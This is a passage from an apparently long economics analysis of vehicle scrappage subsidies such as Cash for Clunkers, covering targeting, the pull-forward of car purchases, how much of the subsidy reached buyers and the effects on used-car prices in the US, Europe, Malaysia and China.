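Programmes can also target the dirtiest cars, though some exclude them. In Delaware, cars with emissions waivers emitted about 60 percent more hydrocarbons than the others. Scrapping them cost a little over $4,000 per ton of hydrocarbons avoided, compared with an estimated $6,000 for a programme open to any pre-1980 car. The Bay Area programme refused cars with waivers and required a valid smog certificate. Dill explains that the owner of a failing car might have repaired it without the buyback, so the smog-check programme might have produced the reduction anyway. Buying cars with waivers removes more pollution per car but makes it less certain that the buyback caused the reduction.

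Supply is a further limit. The 1,034 waivered cars in Delaware yielded fewer than half of the 125 that the company needed.

### Paying more for cars with more driving left

A government can also vary the payment. In the five-car example, suppose it offers five cents for each mile a car has left instead of a flat $800. The owner of car A is offered $50 and keeps the car. The owners of B and C also keep theirs, while the owners of D and E accept $1,400 and $2,700. The government spends $4,100 to prevent 82,000 miles of driving, or $50 per thousand miles, compared with $171 under the flat payment.

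Real officials don't know how many miles a car has left, but they can estimate it. In *How Targeted Vehicle Scrappage Subsidies Can Reduce Pollution Effectively*, the economist Joshua Linn used a simulation of the American household fleet to test how much such estimates would help. The simulation starts with the number of cars and light trucks of each age in 2017, how far people drove them and how much carbon dioxide they emitted per mile. It then moves forward a year at a time to 2050, scrapping old vehicles and adding new ones at rates based on government projections.

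Linn next adds a $500 payment in 2020 for scrapping any vehicle more than ten years old, with no requirement to buy another. He estimates how many more owners would scrap their vehicles using research by Jacobsen and van Benthem on how scrappage rates change with the value of used vehicles. The effect of the subsidy is the difference in emissions between the runs with and without the payment. Dividing the government's spending by that difference gives $610 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

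With the same total budget, making the payment proportional to the future emissions expected for a vehicle's age and class cuts the cost per tonne by about 25 percent. Using the odometer reading as well lowers the cost to about $300 per tonne, though Linn estimated this figure with a simpler model based on individual vehicles in a national travel survey. The reading adds a lot of information because age and class explain only about half of the variation in odometer readings.

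The best payment in Linn's model falls as a vehicle gets older. Older vehicles emit more per mile, but their remaining miles shrink faster than their emission rates rise. Illinois also paid less for older cars in a pilot in the early 1990s. Bearden's *A Clean Air Option* (1996) reports that the state paid $647 for a 1968 car and $902 for a 1979 one.

The answer could be different for smog. In 2000, vehicles from before 1986 accounted for about 12 percent of the miles driven by cars and light trucks in the Bay Area but more than half of that fleet's emissions of reactive organic gases, which help form smog. They emitted at least seven times as much per mile as the newer vehicles. A payment based on those gases might have to rise with vehicle age over part of the age range.

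The odometer result also depends on Linn's explicit but strong assumption that all vehicles of the same model and year last for the same total number of miles. If that total is 200,000, a car that has done 150,000 has 50,000 left, while one that has done 60,000 has 140,000 left and would earn the larger payment. But if the second car is a twenty-year-old spare driven 2,000 miles a year, it would need another 70 years to use up those miles, and it will rust out long before then.

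A bonus for heavily used cars would correct this. Officials could estimate a car's remaining use from its age, its odometer reading and the distance it covered between its last two inspections. Dill suggests that the agency use roadside sensors and vehicle records to find heavily used, dirty cars, then advertise the programme to their owners. She also suggests larger payments for people on low incomes, who would need more than $500 to replace a car they depend on.

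### What finer targeting costs

Finer targeting takes more work, and the Illinois pilot suggests how much. It was the only one of the four state pilots in Bearden's comparison to test the exhaust of every car it bought. The state put the pilot's cost at $7,575 per ton for 43.6 tons of hydrocarbons, which implies total spending of about $330,000, or roughly $1,600 for each of the 207 cars. Since no owner received more than about $900, at least $700 per car went on something other than payments to owners. Some of this may have been research that a permanent programme wouldn't need, but $700 is far above the $50–100 per car that ECMT gives for administration in North American programmes.

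Linn's figures suggest a limit on how much to spend checking each car. If targeting halves the payments needed per tonne, the saving disappears once the extra checks cost about as much per car as the payment itself. A full exhaust test on the Illinois scale could cost nearly that much. Reading an odometer costs almost nothing, since the car is already at the scrapyard. Alberini, Harrington and McConnell (1998) found in *Fleet Turnover and Old Car Scrap Policies* that mileage and condition predict well what an owner will accept, so a quick look at the car may provide much of the useful information.

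Some owners will also sabotage their cars if only those that fail an emissions test qualify. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a selective programme with some cheating would still be no worse than one that paid every willing owner. That seems right if both pay the same amount per car. If failing cars earn more, the government pays cheats more than it would in a programme open to all. A sabotaged car also pollutes more until its owner hands it in.

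If payments depend on the odometer, an owner could wind the reading back to make the car appear to have more miles left, as dishonest used-car sellers have long done. Earlier inspection records would expose many of these cases. A bonus for heavy use might instead lead some owners to drive extra miles to qualify.

### When an idle car is worth buying

Malaysia's transport minister, Anthony Loke, launched a scrappage grant in January 2026 that was meant for cars nobody drives, which all of these remedies treat as bad purchases. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the government would pay up to RM2,000 to owners who replaced a car more than 20 years old with a new Proton or Perodua, the two main local makes, and that the manufacturer would match the payment. The budget of RM10 million covers about 5,000 cars. Loke said that the scheme was for people with cars "long at the roadside", and that owners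 whose cars were worth more second-hand were free to sell them.

One of its two aims is to ease congestion by reducing the number of old and inactive vehicles. A car abandoned at the kerb takes up space all day, and its owner will probably sell it for very little. That makes it a better target for clearing the street than a car in daily use, which would cost more to buy and whose owner would still need to park a replacement.

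The scheme's other aim is road safety. Removing an idle car prevents almost no crashes because nobody uses it, and if the owner had stopped driving, the new Proton adds a car to the traffic. The scheme could improve safety only if it also attracted people who still drove their old cars, and Loke's remarks suggest that they are not its main audience.

Malaysia has many idle cars. By December 2025, more than four million of its nearly 19.7 million registered cars had gone without valid road tax for at least three years. Some may no longer exist, and others may be on private land where they block nobody. The Bay Area's registration rules would exclude almost all of them, which makes sense for a clean-air programme but would defeat the purpose of one meant to clear the roadside.

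## Purchases brought forward in time

Americans bought 1.3 million new cars and light trucks in August 2009, more than in any other month that year, while Cash for Clunkers was paying up to $4,500 towards many of them. *Subsidizing Replacement of Motor Vehicles* (Canis, 2020), a review for the United States Congress, reports that monthly sales then stayed below a million until December and dropped to 696,000 in January 2010. Some people who would have bought cars that winter had probably bought them in August instead. Economists call this effect pull-forward, in which a subsidy makes people buy earlier and a matching fall in purchases follows.

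The further forward a subsidy brings purchases, the more it helps an industry in a slump and the more driving in old cars it can prevent.

### Measuring the rise and the fall

To measure pull-forward, researchers compare actual sales with an estimate of what sales would have been without the subsidy. If *S* is actual sales in a month and *C* is the estimate, the extra sales by the end of month *T* are:

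*E*(*T*) = [*S*(1) − *C*(1)] + [*S*(2) − *C*(2)] + … + [*S*(*T*) − *C*(*T*)]

This running total rises while people buy early and falls in the months when they would otherwise have bought. If it returns to zero, the subsidy changed only the timing of purchases.

The table uses invented numbers for a subsidy that runs in July and August. It compares a group of cities where many cars qualify with a group where few do.

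| Month | Sales, many eligible cars | Sales, few eligible cars | Difference | Running total | Running total if June is the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July | 110 | 95 | +15 | 15 | 20 |
| August | 150 | 100 | +50 | 65 | 80 |
| September | 80 | 100 | −20 | 45 | 70 |
| October | 85 | 100 | −15 | 30 | 65 |
| November | 90 | 100 | −10 | 20 | 65 |
| December | 98 | 108 | −10 | 10 | 73 |
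| January | 90 | 95 | −5 | 5 | 73 |
| February | 95 | 100 | −5 | 0 | 78 |

The count of extra sales is 65 if it stops in August, 10 if it stops in December, and zero if it stops at the end of February, and each figure is correct for the period it covers.

Sales in the other cities show that the whole market was recovering, so June's level of 90 is a poor estimate of what sales would have been without the subsidy. The last column uses that estimate and ends with 78 extra sales that seem to be permanent.

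The American market in 2009 was recovering in much the same way. Canis reports monthly sales well under 700,000 in January and February and more than 900,000 in May, before the programme began. In *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, Mian and Sufi (2010) attribute a jump in sales in March 2010 to Toyota's cheap leases and interest-free loans, which other manufacturers copied. National totals can't show whether that jump would have happened without Cash for Clunkers, but a comparison group that saw the same offers can help separate their effect from the programme's.

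The starting month of the count also matters. Copeland and Kahn (2011), in *The Production Impact of “Cash-for-Clunkers”*, note that sales dipped in June 2009, probably in part because buyers knew the programme was coming. Some of the July and August sales were therefore purchases that people had put off, which a count starting in July misses.

### Cities, countries, car models and households

Mian and Sufi used the method in the table. They counted the eligible cars registered in 957 American cities and towns in July 2008, a year before the programme, and divided each count by the area's new-car sales in 2004. They chose this ratio because it best predicted how many people in each state later used the programme. Sales in high-ratio and low-ratio cities had moved together until June 2009. In August, sales in the high-ratio cities were almost 20 percent above their 2008 monthly average, while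 sales in the low-ratio cities rose only slightly. Sales in the high-ratio cities were then lower than in the others for five months in a row.

To estimate the national effect, Mian and Sufi treated the tenth of cities with the lowest ratios as if the programme had not affected them. They estimated about 360,000 extra sales, an effect that had almost disappeared by the end of March 2010. In the published version (Mian and Sufi, 2012), they estimated 370,000 extra sales and found that lower sales over the next ten months offset most of the increase.

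The national figure may be too low, because even the cities with the lowest ratios had eligible cars. The reversal may also have been incomplete. By June 2010 the best estimate of the lasting effect was slightly below zero, but the top of the 95 percent confidence interval was about two-fifths of the August peak. The evidence for a large reversal is still strong, because Mian and Sufi found no rise or fall as sharp when they repeated the test with other starting months between 2005 and 2008.

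In *Evaluating “Cash-for-Clunkers”*, Li, Linn and Spiller (2013) compared US vehicle sales with Canadian sales. They found about 370,000 extra sales in July and August, which means that about 45 percent of the money went to people who would have bought a new vehicle anyway. The estimate depends heavily on the period measured. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated 390,000 extra sales for July and August but only 250,000 for June to December. In the published version, they could not rule out that the programme produced little or no gain beyond 2009.

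Copeland and Kahn object that Canada had a much milder downturn, so its car market should have had a milder rebound. Canadian sales would then understate how far American sales would have recovered without the programme, and part of that recovery would be wrongly attributed to it. The two economists instead used American sales of models that did not qualify for the credit, along with industrial production data. They estimated 450,000 extra sales by the end of August. The running total fell to 320,000 in September and 142,000 in November, and reached about zero by January 2010.

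Copeland and Kahn compared sales of eligible and ineligible models, so a buyer who switched from an ineligible model to an eligible one to get the credit added a sale to one group and removed one from the other. This exaggerates the programme's effect. Buyers without an eligible trade-in may have switched in the opposite direction. Copeland and Kahn assumed that the net effect of this switching was small.

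Hoekstra and colleagues used Texas registration records for 5.5 million households to compare families whose oldest vehicle was rated at 18 miles per gallon, which qualified, with families whose oldest vehicle was rated at 19, which did not. This avoided comparisons between places or models. Families could not easily make themselves eligible, because the ratings were official and owners had to have held the vehicle for a year.

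Households just inside the eligibility limit were more than 50 percent more likely to buy a new vehicle during the two-month programme than those just outside it. The researchers then extended the comparison one month at a time until the ineligible households had caught up. The gap was still visible eight months after the programme began, but not after nine to eleven months. From this they calculated that, without the subsidy, 59 percent of the subsidised purchases would have taken place during the same two months, and roughly 10 percent in each of the next four two-month periods.

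Those shares imply that the average subsidised purchase happened only about two months early. The average credit was $4,209, so the government paid roughly $2,100 for each month it brought a purchase forward.

| Study | Comparison | Extra sales during the programme | Share of subsidised sales | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mian and Sufi | Cities with few eligible cars | 370,000 | 55% | Mostly within ten months |
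| Li and colleagues | Canada | 370,000 | 55% | No clear gain beyond 2009 |
| Copeland and Kahn | Ineligible models | 450,000 | 66% | Complete by January 2010 |
| Hoekstra and colleagues | Texas households just over the limit | 276,000 (scaled up from Texas) | 41% | Complete by April 2010 |

The low figure from Texas may partly reflect the particular owners whose vehicles were near the limit. Vehicles rated at 17 or 18 miles per gallon accounted for 38 percent of the programme's transactions, and owners of less efficient vehicles may have responded differently. The rapid reversal is the firmest result in this literature because the four studies agree much more closely on the timing of the effect than on its size, even though each has a different possible source of error.

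### Fewer dollars as well as earlier sales

Spending on new vehicles may remain lower even after the number of sales returns to normal. Hoekstra and colleagues compared people in their sample who bought a new vehicle between July 2009 and April 2010, by which time those on either side of the eligibility limit had bought equally often. Eligible buyers had paid about $1,875 less on average. Eligibility raised a buyer's chance of having used the credit by 37 percentage points, so the difference works out to about $5,000 per subsidised purchase ($1,875 / 0.37).

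The researchers attribute this to the fuel economy rules. Buyers could have met them with a more expensive hybrid, but fuel-efficient cars were generally smaller and cheaper, and the programme's most popular purchase was the Toyota Corolla. If half of the participants bought what they would have bought anyway, the other half spent about $10,000 less than they otherwise would have, roughly the price difference between a Chevrolet Equinox sport utility vehicle and a well-equipped Corolla.

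The team also checked whether people bought cheaper cars because they were more worried about the economy in the summer. A standard index of consumer confidence differed by only 0.3 percent between the months when the two groups bought, far too little to explain the gap.

Applied to the whole country, the estimate implies that car makers and dealers took in more money during the programme, but that by February 2010 their total revenue was lower than it would have been without it. By April they had lost up to $4 billion in sales revenue, assuming that Texans near the limit were typical of all participants. If only owners of vehicles rated at 17 or 18 miles per gallon bought cheaper cars and everyone else spent as usual, the loss was $1.0–1.5 billion.

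### What the official forecasts assumed

The government had expected the reversal to take much longer than the seven to ten months that later studies found. Mian and Sufi report that NHTSA assumed three years and the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, assumed five. According to Canis, however, NHTSA assumed that people would otherwise have put off their purchases for up to two years. Both agencies wrote their reports within months of the programme's end, before anyone could observe most of the reversal.

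In April 2010 the council's chair, Christina Romer, and its senior economist Christopher Carroll defended the programme in *Did 'Cash-for-Clunkers' work as intended?* against critics who said the sales had come from the following few months. They cited a survey in which participants said they would otherwise have disposed of their old vehicle an average of 2.87 years later. They concluded that many buyers were thrifty people who could afford a new car but normally waited until the old one had worn out.

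Copeland and Kahn point out that the survey asked when people would have got rid of their old vehicle, which is often not when they would have bought a new one. A man might have planned to buy a car in October and keep his old pickup for another three years to haul firewood. The programme brought his purchase forward by two months but took the pickup off the road three years early. So the survey answers could be accurate and still be of little use for estimating the effect on sales. They are more useful for estimating how much use of old vehicles the programme prevented.

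According to Canis, only 20 percent of survey respondents said they had been planning to buy a new car in the following six months, whereas the Texas records imply that most participants would have bought one within two months. The difference may be partly because people don't plan every purchase. Someone whose gearbox was going to fail in September would not have known it in July. The survey was also voluntary, and only 27 percent of participants answered it.

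### Moving sales into a slump

Supporters' more basic reply was that the programme was meant to bring purchases forward. *Economic Analysis of the Car Allowance Rebate System ("Cash for Clunkers")*, published by the White House Council of Economic Advisers in September 2009, compares this with bringing forward road building or business investment. In a recession, workers and factories stand idle, so producing a car takes less away from other production than it would when everyone is busy. The council wrote in 2010 that the idea was to borrow spending from a time when the economy was likely to be stronger.

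The argument is sound, but it depends on how far forward the purchases were moved. Moving a purchase forward by five years would have taken it from a largely recovered economy, but moving it forward by eight months took it from one that was just as weak. Hoekstra and colleagues note that unemployment was 9.5 percent in July 2009 and 9.9 percent the following April. They calculate that a government would need a discount rate of 208 percent a year to prefer the brief gain in car spending to the larger loss that followed.

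Extra sales must also lead to extra production to create work in factories. Copeland and Kahn found that car makers produced about 200,000 extra vehicles during the programme, less than half the increase in sales. Dealers supplied the rest from stock. More than three-quarters of the subsidised vehicles were 2009 models, most of which manufacturers had already built. Stocks fell from their normal level of about two and a half months' sales to less than one and a half. Low sales in the autumn then let dealers restock without factories increasing production. Measured by quarter, the programme moved production of about 100,000 vehicles, worth less than $2 billion, into the summer.

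Mian and Sufi found no effect on employment in cities with many eligible cars. Their method could miss jobs created elsewhere, though, since a car bought in Iowa may come from a factory in Michigan. Employment did recover faster in cities with many car workers, but the government rescued General Motors and Chrysler at almost the same time. Copeland and Kahn allow that the summer's revenue may also have kept some struggling dealers in business.

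### Why buyers responded so quickly

In *Accelerator or Brake?* (2020), Green, Melzer and colleagues compared households that owned vehicles eligible for the programme with households that owned similar but ineligible ones. They estimate that the programme caused about 500,000 purchases while it ran, or 74 percent of the total, which is considerably more than the earlier estimates. They suggest that the response was so strong because buyers could use the credit as a down payment.

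A credit of $4,500 covered 20 percent of the price of the average new car bought under the programme. With it, a family with a steady income but no savings could get a car loan. The same amount paid out gradually over the life of the loan would have been worth nearly as much to them, but they could not have used it to get the loan.

Owners who owed money on their old vehicle provide evidence for this. They had to repay the loan before they could hand the vehicle in, and few took part. Suppose two people own identical cars worth $1,000, and one owes $3,000 on hers. Both gain $3,500 by exchanging the car for a $4,500 credit, since the debt is due whether or not she takes part, but she must first find $3,000 in cash. If only the size of the subsidy mattered, the two would be about equally likely to accept.

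People who owe money on their cars may differ in other ways, such as having newer vehicles they are less willing to scrap. Still, the finding suggests that the timing and form of a payment can affect the response as much as its amount. It also gives a reason to expect a rapid reversal, because a household only a few months short of a down payment would soon have saved the money and bought a car anyway.

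### France and Germany

Longer schemes can affect sales for many years, because the cars people buy during a subsidy reach replacement age at about the same time. Adda and Cooper (2000), in *Balladurette and Juppette*, modelled the two French schemes of 1994–1996, which the public had nicknamed after the prime ministers Balladur and Juppé. In the model, each household decides every year whether to keep or replace its car, depending on the car's age. Adding up these decisions gives new-car sales and the number of cars of each age. They estimated the model on data from before the subsidies and then used it to simulate the subsidies' effects.

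"Balladurette and Juppette: A Discrete Analysis of Scrapping Subsidies" found that France's scrappage subsidies in the 1990s raised car sales at first, but sales were then low for a period because the subsidies had removed many of the cars that owners would have replaced next. Government revenue also rose at first but was lower in the long run than it would have been without the schemes.

To see how the waves arise, suppose drivers always replace their cars after ten years and 10,000 cars reach that age every year. In year 1, a government subsidy persuades everyone whose car is at least eight years old to replace it.

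| Year | Sales without the subsidy | Sales with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 and 3 | 10,000 a year | 0 |
| 4 to 10 | 10,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
| 11 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 12 and 13 | 10,000 a year | 0 |

By the end of year 3 the effect on total sales is zero, so a researcher who stopped measuring there would conclude that the subsidy had no further effect. But in year 11, all 30,000 cars from the first boom need replacing. Real drivers keep their cars for different lengths of time, so each wave of replacements is more spread out than the last.

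The effect of Germany's 2009 scheme is hard to establish because the financial crisis was depressing sales at the same time. Germans registered 3.09 million new cars in 2008, 3.81 million in 2009 and 2.92 million in 2010. If sales would otherwise have stayed at their 2008 level, the scheme added about 720,000 sales in 2009, and only about a quarter of that increase reversed in 2010. If the crisis would instead have cut sales by 15 percent in both years, the scheme added nearly 1.2 million in 2009, and none of that increase had reversed by the end of 2010.

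Economists have used several methods to estimate what car sales would have been without the subsidies. *Pull-Forward Effects in the German Car Scrappage Scheme* (Böckers, Heimeshoff and Müller, 2012) used time-series models of German registrations. *Synthesizing Cash for Clunkers* (Klößner and Pfeifer, 2015) compared Germany with a weighted average of other countries and found a strongly positive effect on sales. *Scrapping Subsidies during the Financial Crisis* (Grigolon, Leheyda and Verboven, 2016) compared European countries that had started schemes at different times and concluded that the subsidies had prevented a much deeper fall in sales in 2009.

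A forecast based on past registrations may not account for a crisis unlike any in the data. Comparisons with other countries are limited because more than 15 had introduced similar programmes, leaving few without one. Neither method provides a comparison as close as the one between Texan households whose cars differed by one mile per gallon, so the German results deserve less confidence than the American ones.

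### China in 2026

The largest current test is in China, where consumers made more than 11.5 million subsidised car trade-ins in 2025. Retail car sales then fell by 20.2 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Purchases brought forward may explain some of the fall, but several other things had also changed.

Some of the fall would occur even if nobody had bought early. Suppose normal sales are 100 a year and a subsidy adds 10 that would not otherwise have happened. When the subsidy ends, sales return from 110 to 100, a fall of 9 percent. If five of those ten purchases had been brought forward from the following year, sales would drop to 95, a fall of 14 percent. The annual change therefore includes both the end of the extra sales and the gap left by early buyers.

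The subsidy continued in 2026 but became less generous for cheaper cars. Buyers who scrapped an old car had previously received a fixed payment of ¥20,000 towards an electric car or plug-in hybrid, or ¥15,000 towards a petrol car. They now received 12 percent of the new car's price for the first group and 10 percent for the second, with the old payments as maximums. At the same time, buyers of electric cars and plug-in hybrids, who had been exempt from the 10 percent purchase tax, began paying half of it. The table shows the combined effect on someone scrapping an old car, with the purchase tax calculated on the price before value-added tax.

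| New car | Loss of subsidy | Extra purchase tax |
|---|---|---|
| Electric, ¥100,000 | ¥8,000 | About ¥4,400 |
| Electric, ¥200,000 | None | About ¥8,800 |
| Petrol, ¥100,000 | ¥5,000 | None |
| Petrol, ¥200,000 | None | None |

These differences can help separate the causes. Neither change affected more expensive petrol cars, so a fall in their sales would reflect weak demand, purchases already brought forward or a shift towards electric cars. A larger fall in sales of cheap petrol cars would point to the subsidy cut, and a larger fall in sales of expensive electric cars would point to the tax. The comparison would be rough, because buyers can switch between types and a weak economy may hit buyers of cheap cars hardest.

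The tax change also led some people to buy earlier. The government had announced it in 2023, so anyone considering an electric car had a reason to buy before the end of 2025, whether or not they had an old car to scrap.

Dua's survey suggests that the reversal will be slower than in the United States. If participants did replace their cars an average of 1.2 years early, the purchases brought forward into 2024 and 2025 will continue to reduce sales well after the first half of 2026. But American participants also thought they had acted years early, while sales records there indicate that they had acted only months early.

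## What happens to prices and to the old vehicles that remain

A scrappage subsidy can change the prices of both new and used cars. A dealer who knows that a customer has a $4,500 credit may hold out for a higher price and so capture part of the subsidy. Destroying old cars can make the remaining ones more valuable, which can raise costs for people who never buy new. It also gives owners more reason to repair their old cars, so the net number taken off the road may be smaller than the number scrapped.

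### How much of the subsidy buyers kept

Economists call the share of a subsidy that reaches the buyer its pass-through. If a dealer would normally sell a car for $20,000 but charges $20,900 to a customer with a $4,500 credit, the customer saves $3,600 and the pass-through is 80 percent.

Busse, Knittel and colleagues (2012), in *Did “Cash for Clunkers” Deliver?*, found that American buyers received the full amount of the credit. They used records of about a million sales at new-car dealers between July 2008 and December 2010, including the price each buyer negotiated. They compared buyers who used the credit with other buyers of the same model, trim and engine, and allowed for weekly price changes in each class of vehicle.

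Buyers gave up their old cars in return for the credit, so the team also estimated each car's value from similar trade-ins before the programme and subtracted it from the credit. The net credit averaged $2,390, which implies that the typical old car was worth about $1,800.

Buyers paid $1.01 less for every dollar of net credit, which is statistically indistinguishable from full pass-through. During the same weeks, they kept only 82 percent of manufacturers' rebates. Dealers captured some of the government credit when they had only one or two qualifying vehicles left, which lowered pass-through to 88 percent, but stocks were that low in fewer than 1 percent of sales.

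This method compares buyers in the same week, so it would miss a price increase that dealers charged everyone. But manufacturers made qualifying models cheaper during the programme by raising their average rebate from $1,448 in the preceding months to $2,070. The average then fell to $1,357 after the programme ended. Rebates on other models stayed at about $1,680 during the programme. With 82 percent pass-through, the extra $622 saved a buyer about $510. Of the 11 largest manufacturers, only Mercedes-Benz did not raise its rebates on qualifying models. Buyers could use the credit on any make, so each manufacturer had a reason to compete for them.

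In Germany, the effect of the €2,500 scrappage premium on what buyers paid dealers depended on the price of the car. *The incidence of Cash for Clunkers* (Kaul, Pfeifer and Witte, 2012) compares the prices paid by subsidised and unsubsidised buyers, using individual sales from 2007 to 2010. Dealers kept about 8 percent of the premium, or €200, on a €12,000 car and none of it on an €18,000 car. On a €32,000 car, they gave subsidised buyers an extra discount of about €1,100.

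The Spanish evidence is less favourable to buyers. Under Spain's Plan 2000E, the national government contributed €500, most regions another €500 and the manufacturer €1,000. In *Evaluation of subsidies programs to sell green cars*, Jiménez, Perdiguero and García (2011) tracked the manufacturers' prices of 732 car versions, 289 of which qualified. During the plan's first four months, the prices of qualifying versions rose by about €1,000 relative to the others. The standard error was more than €500, so the true increase could have been close to zero or as much as €2,000. They found no clear effect in later months.

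In the published version, Jiménez and colleagues (2016) also compared prices with those of the same vehicles in Slovenia and reduced the estimate to €600. They found no increase in sales.

In the plan's first four months, the average price of non-qualifying versions was 7.7 percent lower than before the plan, while that of qualifying versions was 0.2 percent higher. These raw averages suggest that manufacturers may have kept part of the subsidy mainly by not cutting the prices of qualifying versions in a slump.

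| Programme and car | Subsidy | Change in the seller's price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all qualifying models | $2,390 on average, net of the old car's value | None detected | About $2,400 |
| Germany, €12,000 car | €2,500 | €200 higher | €2,300 |
| Germany, €18,000 car | €2,500 | None | €2,500 |
| Germany, €32,000 car | €2,500 | €1,100 lower | €3,600 |
| Spain, average qualifying version | €2,000, half of it from the manufacturer | €600 higher | €1,400 |

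The 2011 Spanish study concluded that manufacturers had taken half of the subsidy. But manufacturers had contributed €1,000 to it, so a €1,000 price rise would only have recovered their own contribution, and the buyer would still have gained as much as taxpayers spent. Buyers of a qualifying version who had no old car to scrap clearly lost, because they paid the higher price and received no subsidy.

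### Why the results differ

Part of the difference arises because the American and German studies used the prices customers paid, while the Spanish one used manufacturers' prices. If Spanish dealers gave larger discounts when manufacturers raised prices, buyers kept more of the subsidy than the table shows.

The buyer's share of a subsidy also depends on how many unsold cars dealers have. In a competitive market, that share is *S* ÷ (*S* + *D*), where *S* is the percentage increase in the number of cars offered when the price rises by 1 percent, and *D* is the percentage fall in the number that customers want. A dealer with a full lot can sell many more cars at the current price, so *S* is very large and the buyer gets nearly all of the subsidy. When the dealer has only two suitable cars left, *S* is small until the next delivery, and the buyer gets a smaller share. This fits the American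 pattern, in which the buyer's share fell only at the lowest stock levels.

The formula can't produce a share above 100 percent, so the large discounts on expensive German cars need another explanation. A €2,500 premium is 21 percent of the price of a €12,000 car but only 8 percent of the price of a €32,000 one, so it attracted many more buyers to cheap cars. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Effectiveness of Scrapping Schemes for Vehicles* (2010), the cheapest segments accounted for two-thirds of the extra sales under the European schemes of 2009, and medium-sized, large and luxury cars together accounted for 1.4 percent. Dealers in cheap cars therefore had less need to bargain, while dealers in expensive cars were still in a slump and may have offered discounts to win some of the subsidised customers.

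Customers can also bargain better when they know how much money is available. Jiménez and colleagues cite earlier American research on manufacturers' promotions, in which buyers obtained 70–90 percent of discounts offered to customers but only 30–40 percent of those offered to dealers. The earlier researchers attributed the gap to customers' lack of information. The amount of the Cash for Clunkers credit was public, so dealers could not easily hide it.

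### Why destroying 100 cars can remove fewer than 100

Suppose a region has 10,000 old cars worth $2,000 each. In a normal year, owners scrap 1,000 of them and drivers want the other 9,000. The government then buys and destroys 100 cars that would have stayed in use, and each seller looks for another old car.

At $2,000, drivers still want 9,000 cars but only 8,900 remain, so the price rises. If each 1 percent increase leads owners to scrap 0.7 percent fewer cars and drivers to want 0.2 percent fewer, the market balances again once the price has risen by 4 percent.

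| | No programme | 100 destroyed, old price | 100 destroyed, new price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,080 |
| Destroyed by the government | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Scrapped by owners | 1,000 | 1,000 | 972 |
| Left on the road | 9,000 | 8,900 | 8,928 |
| Wanted by drivers | 9,000 | 9,000 | 8,928 |

The government destroyed 100 cars, but the number on the road fell by only 72, because owners kept 28 that they would have scrapped if the price had not risen. If the government paid $1,000 per car, each net removal cost about $1,390.

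The offset depends on how easily drivers can do without an old car. In the example, each 1 percent price increase keeps 7 cars from the scrapyard and leads drivers to want 18 fewer old cars, so the offset is 7 ÷ (7 + 18), or 28 percent. If drivers could easily switch to buses or newer cars and wanted 1 percent fewer old cars for each 1 percent increase, the offset would be only 7 percent. The cars that owners keep are also near the end of their lives, so some may last only a little longer.

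What the sellers do next affects the price just as much. If all 100 had bought new cars, drivers would have wanted 8,900 old cars, the same number that remained, and the price would not have changed. A trade-in condition can therefore reduce scarcity. Without one, sellers may buy another old car, though nearly half of those in the Bay Area switched to a vehicle they already had.

Used cars can still become scarce when a subsidy requires participants to trade in an old car for a new one. If a participant would have bought a new car anyway and sold the old one, the subsidy removes a car from the used market without reducing the number of people who want a used car.

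### How costlier new cars keep old ones running

The economist Howard Gruenspecht described a related problem in 1982. A stricter standard for new vehicles is meant to clean up the fleet, but it can also keep old cars on the road by making new ones more expensive to build. Some people respond by keeping their old cars or buying used ones, which raises used-car prices and makes more repairs worthwhile. Ignoring scrap value, a $1,600 repair isn't worthwhile on a car that would then be worth $1,500. If used-car prices rose by 10 percent, the repaired car would be worth $1,650, and the repair would be worthwhile.

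*Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2015) estimates how strongly a car's value affects whether its owner scraps it. The paper uses changes in the price of gasoline, which affect the value of a car that uses a lot of fuel more than the value of an economical one, and compares how the values and scrapping rates of different models changed. Simply comparing prices and scrapping would be misleading because a car in bad condition is both cheap and likely to be scrapped.

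Their estimate is −0.7, the figure used in the example above. It means that a 10 percent rise in a car's value reduces scrapping by about 7 percent. If owners normally scrap 5 percent of a type of car each year, they would scrap about 4.65 percent after such a rise. The example's figure for drivers' demand is invented.

Jacobsen and van Benthem put their estimate into a model of fuel economy standards and found that 13–16 percent of the expected fuel savings was lost through the used-car market. That percentage does not apply directly to scrappage programmes, which raise used-car values by removing old cars. But owners weigh repairs the same way under both policies, so an official who ignores their response will overestimate what a programme achieves.

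### Did Cash for Clunkers raise used-car prices?

In September 2010, Republicans on the House Budget Committee gave Cash for Clunkers a mock "Budget Boondoggle Award". Their paper, *The Victims of Cash for Clunkers’ ‘Success’* (2010), called it "an expensive and bumpy ride for many American consumers". Critics often say that destroying so many cars made used ones much more expensive.

That is unlikely for the market as a whole, because the programme destroyed only 677,842 vehicles, less than 1 percent of those on American roads. In the example above, the price rises by only 4 percent, even though 1 percent of cars are removed and every seller is assumed to look for another old car. Cash for Clunkers removed a smaller share, and every participant got a new vehicle.

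A fall in new-car sales could have done much more than the programme to make used cars scarce. Hoekstra and colleagues report that annual sales dropped from more than 16 million in 2007 to around 10 million in 2009. That annual drop of about six million vehicles is nearly nine times the number the programme destroyed. Many of those vehicles would have reached the used market over the following years.

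The programme could still have raised prices for the kinds of vehicle it removed, which were mostly old pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles with high mileage. Busse and colleagues tested this with data covering 90 percent of the used vehicles sold at American wholesale auctions. They used the trade-ins of July and August 2009 to estimate how mileage, fuel economy, model year and region affected the chance that an owner had traded in a vehicle under the programme. They then scored each auctioned vehicle on how closely it resembled those trade-ins and compared prices across the scores.

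The average price of the vehicles with the highest scores was $146 lower during the programme than in the months before it, and $368 lower in the month after it ended. Their prices still fell when the team adjusted for season and gasoline prices. If the programme had caused a shortage, these vehicles' prices should have risen the most.

These results make a large price increase unlikely but are too imprecise to rule out a small one. The highest-scoring vehicles had sold for only about $1,130 on average before the programme, so a $368 fall is almost a third of their value. Destroying similar vehicles could hardly have caused a drop that large. The recession may have contributed, or the vehicles sent to auction may have been in worse condition, for example because owners handed in the better ones for the credit.

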